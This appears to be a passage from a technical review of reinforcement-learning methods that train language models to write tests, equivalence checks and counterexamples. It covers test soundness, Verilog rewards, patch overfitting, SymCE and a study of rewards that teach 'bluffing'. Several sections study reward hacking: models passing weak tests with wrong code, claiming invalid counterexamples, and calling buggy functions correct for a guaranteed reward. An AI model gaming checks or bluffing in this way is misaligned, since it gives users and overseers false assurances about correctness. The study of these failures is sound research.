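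Soundness also matters when the model uses its tests to choose among its own programs. It writes N candidates and K tests, then keeps the candidate that passes the most tests. Let α be the chance that a test is unsound, and δ the chance that a test is sound and breaks a given wrong candidate, taking the candidate that is hardest to break. If at least one candidate is correct, the tests are independent and δ is greater than α, the chance of choosing a wrong candidate is at most

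(N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)²/2).

With 16 candidates and 64 tests, a difference of 0.5 between δ and α keeps this chance below about 0.5%. With a difference of 0.25, the formula gives a number above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The first stage of training lowers α, and the second raises δ.

Both methods reward a test for finding a single bug. *PBT-Bench* (2026) proposes rewarding models for exposing every violation of a specification, after finding that Claude Opus 4.8 could write property-based tests but didn't test the whole specification unless asked.

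### What the code writer gains

Xu and colleagues compared their method with training on only one of the two tasks. The table shows the share of problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved on its first attempt, and after using its own tests to choose among 16 programs on TACO and 32 on LiveCodeBench:

| Training | TACO, first attempt | TACO, after choosing | LiveCodeBench, first attempt | LiveCodeBench, after choosing |
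|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 5.8% | 14.4% | 22.0% |
| Writing programs | 11.2% | 11.9% | 18.5% | 21.1% |
| Writing tests | 7.9% | 15.4% | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| Both | 12.3% | 20.5% | 20.6% | 27.5% |

Learning to write tests made the model slightly better at writing programs, even when it received no training on programs. Only the tests supplied with each problem were used to score its programs, so the gain must come from what the model learned while writing tests, perhaps about edge cases.

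The counterexamples themselves may add nothing to this gain. A 7-billion-parameter model that stayed on the first stage for the whole of its training solved 24.2% of TACO problems on its first attempt, and one that also went through the second stage, which uses counterexamples, solved 24.1%. When the model chose among 16 programs using its own tests and one supplied test, the second stage raised the result from 36.7% to 39.4%, so training on counterexamples did improve its ability to recognize a correct program.

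*ATGEN* provides more direct evidence that better tests can produce a better code-writing model. Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs, rewarding it for passing generated tests. The model solved more problems on two benchmarks when the tests came from their trained test writer than when they came from an untrained model or an earlier test writer. The trained test writer's tests broke more programs and had more accurate expected outputs, so this result doesn't show which difference led to the improvement.

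### Equivalence tests for circuits

In *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits, using automated equivalence tests. A simulator gives the model's circuit and a reference circuit the same random inputs and compares their outputs. For circuits without memory, it runs 100 sequences of 1,000 inputs. For circuits with memory, it also varies the reset signal, because their outputs can depend on earlier inputs.

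The model first learned from 87,000 answers written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. It then went through reinforcement learning on about 3,100 problems, with a reward of 1 if the output format was right and every simulated output matched, and 0 otherwise. The results on separate benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| RTLLM v1.1 | 57.4% | 72.9% |
| RTLLM v2 | 57.2% | 68.0% |
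| VerilogEval v2, from specifications | 65.2% | 68.8% |
| VerilogEval v1, Machine | 76.2% | 76.5% |

Zhu and colleagues removed problems resembling the benchmarks from the training data, so the results are good evidence of generalization to new circuits. Benchmark performance suffered little, although the chance of at least one success in ten attempts fell from 87.0% to 85.7% on the Machine subset of VerilogEval v1.

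The equivalence tests behind the reward caught only 65% of the subtle mistakes that another language model planted in circuits with memory. Random inputs are bad at finding rare failures. If a circuit with one 32-bit input gives a wrong output for a single value, 100,000 random inputs have about a 1 in 43,000 chance of including that value, while a formal equivalence check would find the error.

Formal verifiers can also give misleading results. Tran (2026), in *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification*, put counterexamples from a formal verifier in GPT-4o's prompt, without changing the model's weights. The system reliably repaired one of six circuits. Another repair was correct, but the system rejected it because the verifier didn't search far enough to reach a required state. Tran also found that one way of attaching properties to a circuit made the verifier ignore them without warning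 and report success for any design. If that result were used as a training reward, every design would receive the maximum score.

### Repairs that fit only the visible tests

Researchers in automated program repair have long known that a patch can pass every available test and still be wrong, a problem they call patch overfitting. For example, if the faulty sorting function is patched to return a list unchanged when all its numbers are equal, it handles [0, 0] correctly but still drops a zero from [0, 0, 1]. If patches like this keep earning full reward, training can make a model more likely to write them, just as Tan's models earned reward for trivial programs that met weak specifications.

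In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues measured how often programs that passed unit tests failed property-based tests written by language models. For programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate was 2.8% to 15.3%. On one benchmark, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a held-out set of tests still failed the property-based tests. Some of these failures may come from errors in the properties rather than in the programs.

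The gap can be much wider on hard problems. In one example from Xu and colleagues, three of a model's 32 programs passed all the public tests, but two of those three were wrong. The same model wrote a test that both wrong programs failed.

Repairs based on visible tests can also overfit to those tests. In *PGS*, a model tried to repair programs that had failed HumanEval's hidden tests. With feedback from the visible tests, 23.1% of the programs then passed the hidden tests. With feedback from property violations instead, 53.8% did. With feedback from the hidden tests, the rate was 76.9%, but the same tests were used to measure success, so some of these repairs may overfit too.

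To show that training caused overfitting, researchers would also need to measure the gap before training. Kadam comes close by checking programs against the output of a reference program, both on the original tasks and on 132 tasks from the libraries' own tutorials:

| Check | Untrained model | Ordinary GRPO | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based tests, original tasks | 28.5% | 52.7% | 61.4% |
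| Reference output, original tasks | not given | 44.7% | 54.2% |
| Reference output, tutorial tasks | 21.4% | 43.6% | 51.8% |

The untrained model has a quarter fewer successes in the bottom row than in the top row, and the trained models have about a sixth fewer. These results show no sign that training on the property-based tests made the models fit the tests at the expense of correctness. Most of the drop probably comes from tests that were too weak to begin with and from the change of tasks.

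The property-based tests were weakest on long programs. Among code that passed them, 95.4% of single library calls gave the reference output, but only 76.6% of complete programs did. The reference comparison covers a fixed set of inputs, so some programs that match it may also be wrong.

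## Training a model to refute false statements

*ATGEN* trained its test writer only on faulty programs, so the test writer never had to recognize a correct one. People who look for a counterexample often don't know whether one exists, so a model that refutes claims must also recognize when a claim is true. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* found that training on counterexamples alone can destroy this ability. The paper used SymCE, its collection of false mathematical claims, each with its own checking program.

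### Making false claims from theorems

A theorem states that a conclusion follows from certain hypotheses. Dropping a hypothesis often makes the statement false. One theorem in SymCE, applied to the rational numbers, concerns √a + √b. If none of a, b and ab is the square of a rational number, the lowest-degree polynomial equation with rational coefficients that √a + √b satisfies is

x⁴ − 2(a + b)x² + (a − b)² = 0.

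SymCE drops the hypothesis that a is not a square, which makes a = 1 and b = 2 a counterexample. The remaining hypotheses hold, because b and ab are both 2, which is not a square. But 1 + √2 also satisfies x² − 2x − 1 = 0, which has a lower degree.

The researchers dropped one hypothesis at a time from 6,748 undergraduate theorems, which gave 18,262 candidate claims. Some candidates are still true because the dropped hypothesis was redundant, so the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each candidate, wrote a Python program to check counterexamples to it, and proposed a counterexample. This left 4,707 claims. For 2,318 of them, the program works but no counterexample has passed it, so a few may be true.

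### Turning the check into a reward

The model being trained answers with a line of Python that describes a counterexample, or "NONE" if it doesn't find one. The checking program reports whether each remaining hypothesis holds and whether the conclusion fails, and a counterexample is valid only if all of these are true. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions and agreed with 173.

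The researchers compared two rewards. The outcome-only reward is 1 if the conclusion fails, 0 if it holds, and −1 if the code doesn't run. The partial-credit reward gives 0.65 for a failing conclusion, up to 0.25 for the share of hypotheses that hold, and 0.10 for the right format. It subtracts 0.30 for "NONE" and 1 for code that doesn't run. If the program for the √a + √b claim checks only the two remaining hypotheses, the rewards are:

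| Answer | Remaining hypotheses | Conclusion | Outcome-only reward | Partial-credit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 2 | both hold | fails | 1 | 1.00 |
| a = 2, b = 3 | both hold | holds | 0 | 0.35 |
| a = 1, b = 4 | neither holds | fails | 1 | 0.75 |
| NONE | – | – | 0 | −0.20 |
| Code that doesn't run | – | – | −1 | −0.90 |

The outcome-only reward does not check the hypotheses, so a = 1 and b = 4 receives the full reward without refuting the claim. After training with either reward, about a tenth of the model's test answers had this fault. The test counted only valid counterexamples as successes.

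### Losing the ability to accept a true claim

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,000 false claims with counterexamples. They then continued with GRPO on 3,506 other claims, once with each reward. They tested the models on 201 held-out false claims and 347 true theorems. For the theorems they used two prompts. The usual prompt, also used in training, asks for a counterexample, so the right answer is "NONE". The direct prompt asks whether the theorem is true or false. The table gives the results of the main run, with averages over four runs in parentheses:

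| Training | False claims refuted | True theorems recognized, usual prompt | True theorems recognized, direct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 27% | 36% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35% (34%) | 0% (0%) | 21% (16%) |
| Plus partial-credit reward | 50% (49%) | 34% (33%) | 73% (71%) |
| Plus outcome-only reward | 50% (46%) | 65% (66%) | 84% (75%) |

Every claim in the fine-tuning data came with a counterexample, so the model could fit the data by always producing one. It then produced supposed counterexamples to true theorems as well. Given a theorem about when a limit of continuous functions is continuous, it offered the sequence xⁿ, a textbook example that violates one of the theorem's assumptions. When asked directly, it called 70% of the true theorems false.

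This loss is the best-supported result of the study. Recognition under the usual prompt fell to 0% in all four Qwen runs and in both runs of a second model, Gemma-3-4B, which had started at 40%. General mathematics tests would not have revealed the loss. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, Qwen scored 83% before training, 82% after fine-tuning and 88% after reinforcement learning.

Whether reinforcement learning made the model better than it was originally is less certain. The untrained model often ran out of space before giving a verdict, and the 27% score counts these cases as failures. If the last "true" or "false" in the unfinished reasoning counts as the verdict, the untrained model scores 86% under the usual prompt, compared with 69% after training with the outcome-only reward. This scoring method is probably too generous, but reinforcement learning may have restored only part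 of the ability lost in fine-tuning.

### Why the two rewards differ

The two rewards produced about equally good refuters, but recognition of true theorems under the usual prompt differed by 31 percentage points in the main run. The researchers attribute this gap to how each reward scores the model when it can't find a counterexample. Under the outcome-only reward, a failed attempt and "NONE" both score 0, so the model loses nothing by giving up. Under the partial-credit reward, a failed attempt can score 0.35 while "NONE" scores -0.20, so trying always scores higher than giving up. On the held-out false claims, the model gave up on 10% after outcome-only training and on 2% after partial-credit training. Partial credit had helped models prove programs, but nearly all of those tasks had a solution.

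Equal rewards explain why training did not discourage "NONE", but not why "NONE" became more common. The penalty for code that doesn't run may partly explain the increase. Before reinforcement learning, 18% of the model's answers did not run. On a claim it could not refute, an attempt would therefore have received an average reward of about −0.18, compared with 0 for "NONE".

The researchers blame partial credit in particular, but their comparison does not separate its effect from that of the penalty for "NONE". For a = 2 and b = 3, the partial-credit reward exceeds the reward for "NONE" by 0.55. The difference would still be 0.25 without the penalty and 0.30 without the credit for hypotheses, so either one alone would be enough to favor a failed attempt. A run with the penalty but no partial credit would show which matters more.

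Under the usual prompt, the outcome-only reward led in all four runs, by 22 to 42 points. It also led by 61% to 27% on the 197 theorems whose altered versions were not in the training data. Under the direct prompt, it led by only 4 points on average and was behind in one run. Gemma scored 59% with the outcome-only reward and 53% with partial credit under the direct prompt, in a single run each. The researchers did not report Gemma's results under the usual prompt after reinforcement learning.

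The advantage is therefore clear only for one model, and only where the right answer is "NONE", which the partial-credit reward penalizes. The rewards may have changed how readily the model writes "NONE" more than how well it tells true claims from false ones. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of discrimination, d′, which compares how often the model writes "NONE" for true claims (65% and 34% under the two rewards) with how often it does so for false ones (10% and 2%). Here d′ is 1.6 to 1.7 for both rewards. This estimate is rough, since the 2% is only about four claims, but it fits the proposed mechanism.

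### Proving the counterexample in Lean

*Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also drops hypotheses from theorems, but its models must prove in Lean that each counterexample works. One model proposes a counterexample in ordinary language, and a second writes the proof. The method generated about 575,000 problems.

Few early attempts refute the whole claim, so Li and colleagues added a second reward for an easier task, proving that something can violate the hypothesis dropped from the original theorem. Any counterexample must violate that hypothesis, because the original theorem is true. The reward is given even if the proof does not refute the whole claim. In one of their examples, a sequence of whole numbers follows a rule under which x(14) = x(13) + 103. The original theorem states that if x(13) is not 420, then x(14) is not 523. When the hypothesis that x(13) is not 420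 is dropped, a counterexample needs x(14) = 523, which forces x(13) to be 420.

The models solved about 49% of validation problems on the first attempt when trained with both rewards, and 43% with the main reward alone. Most of the overall improvement came from better proof writing. Using the trained proof writer with the untrained counterexample model raised the score from 26% to 47%, while using the trained counterexample model with the untrained proof writer raised it to 31%.

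Li and colleagues did not test their models on true statements, so training may have caused the same loss as in SymCE. The loss would do less harm when Lean checks every answer, because Lean rejects invalid refutations and the only harm is wasted computation. The SymCE programs could also reject invalid refutations, but someone who asks a model about a new claim usually has no such program.

Lean also can't check whether a problem states the intended claim. In an early draft of the paper, the goal in the example above was x(14) ≠ 523. A sequence with x(14) = 0 meets that goal but refutes nothing, and the draft presented it as a correct answer. Li and colleagues corrected the example in October 2026 without changing their results or stating whether they had rerun the experiments.

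### When a reward teaches bluffing

SymCE's training never rewards a model for accepting a true claim. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a task that includes both true and false claims and rewards correct verdicts on both. The model reads a short Python function and must either call it correct or call it buggy and give an input on which it fails. Half the functions are correct, and the other half contain a single change. For example, a function for the nth term of an arithmetic progression should return a + (n − 1)d, but the faulty version returns a + (n − 2)d. For a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the correct result is 9 and the faulty version returns 7, so this input earns the reward.

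Passing tests can't prove a function correct, so the model receives a reward of b = 0.3 for the verdict "correct" without any check on whether it is true. It receives r for a valid failing input and 0 for an invalid one. Bottman and Oblomkov could have caught every faulty function with the hidden tests, but they left those tests out so that each faulty function would represent a bug that tests miss. They use the term "bluff" for calling such a function correct, which always receives 0.3.

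If the model's failing inputs are valid with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. GRPO should therefore favor honest attempts when pr/b is above 1 and bluffs when it is below 1. Bottman and Oblomkov's 3-billion-parameter coding model had p = 0.735 before reinforcement learning, which puts the threshold at r ≈ 0.41. They trained this model with r set to 0.39, 0.51, 0.82 and 1.23, and trained a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, at the same ratios:

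| pr/b | Coding model: faulty functions called buggy | Coding model: correct functions called correct | Phi: faulty functions called buggy | Phi: correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

The runs lasted 100 steps, except for Phi at a ratio of 1.25, which ran for 200. At a ratio of 0.95, the coding model earned on average only 0.015 less for an honest attempt than for a bluff, but it stopped reporting bugs within 20 steps.

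At 1.25, the coding model also fell to 0% before it began to recover. The simple comparison of pr with b doesn't predict this, because it leaves out the correct functions. Training on those makes the verdict "correct" more likely for faulty functions too. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this spillover from the models' gradients and found that an update from a correct function moves the verdict on a faulty one about 0.9 to 1.0 times as far as an update from another faulty function. They calculated that the ratio must be about 2.1, not 1.25, for bug reports to increase from the start. At about 2.2, the spillover in the opposite direction becomes strong enough that the model starts calling correct functions buggy.

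The results at 2 and 3 fit this calculation, although each code result comes from a single run. A larger reward for finding bugs therefore made the models worse at recognizing correct code, even though half of the training data consisted of correct functions.

### A race between bluffs and better attempts

The probability p can rise during training, because the checker rewards only valid attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether training can raise p above the threshold for a model that starts below it. They used logic puzzles in which a model decides whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. To show that it does not follow, the model must list everything that does follow, and a program checks the list. The model needs no valid proof to be rewarded for the opposite verdict, so that verdict has the same role as "correct" in the code task.

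As a control, they replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at the model's original success rate, whether or not they were valid. At a ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with the checker bluffed more at first and then recovered, ending with 68% to 85% honest verdicts. All four trained with the lottery ended with 1% or less. Attempts improved only with the checker, and they improved soon enough to earn more reward than bluffs.

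This suggests starting with a generous reward for valid attempts and reducing it once the model has improved. On harder puzzles, three runs that started this way ended with 78% to 82% honest verdicts, compared with 20% to 47% for three runs given the lower reward from the start.

In the models that ended up bluffing, training changed the answers much more than the internal information that distinguished the two kinds of puzzle. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the original model's internal activations. On the easier puzzles, the classifier still ranked the two kinds correctly in 92% to 99% of pairs after honest verdicts had become much less common.

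No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, whether on these puzzles, with either code model, or on a mathematics task in which the model could answer "I don't know". Some runs with the checker survived at ratios slightly below 1, as the race would predict. But the largest model had only 3.8 billion parameters, and the prediction depends on a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that dividing by it would lower the threshold on one set of puzzles to about 0.77, but they did not train a model that way.

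### Mixing true and false cases

In one run, they trained the coding model only on faulty functions, at a ratio of 1.25. After 30 steps it called every function buggy, whether faulty or correct. When the training data also included correct functions, at the same ratio, the model still called 97% of correct functions correct after 100 steps. The correct examples kept the model from calling everything buggy, but they also caused the early drop in bug reports.

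One-sided data harmed the model in this run despite the checker and reinforcement learning. In SymCE, by contrast, outcome-only training on supposedly false claims made the model better at accepting true ones. It is unclear why the results differ. Correct and faulty functions differ in only one place, so a change in how the model judges one may spread more easily to the other. The SymCE model had also already stopped recognizing true theorems under the usual prompt, so its score there could only rise.

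The SymCE researchers did not add true theorems to their training data, the obvious remedy, arguing that this would have hidden the effect of the rewards. For a model that gives verdicts, the code experiments are a good reason to include both true and false cases, set the reward for each verdict with the other in mind, and report accuracy on both, since a test of false claims alone would have missed the SymCE model's 0% on true ones.

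The same remedy may not work for physical control. A ship or cart-pole controller chooses movements, so it gives no verdict for one-sided training to bias. The cart-pole controller's reward also fell even though half of its training was on ordinary cases.
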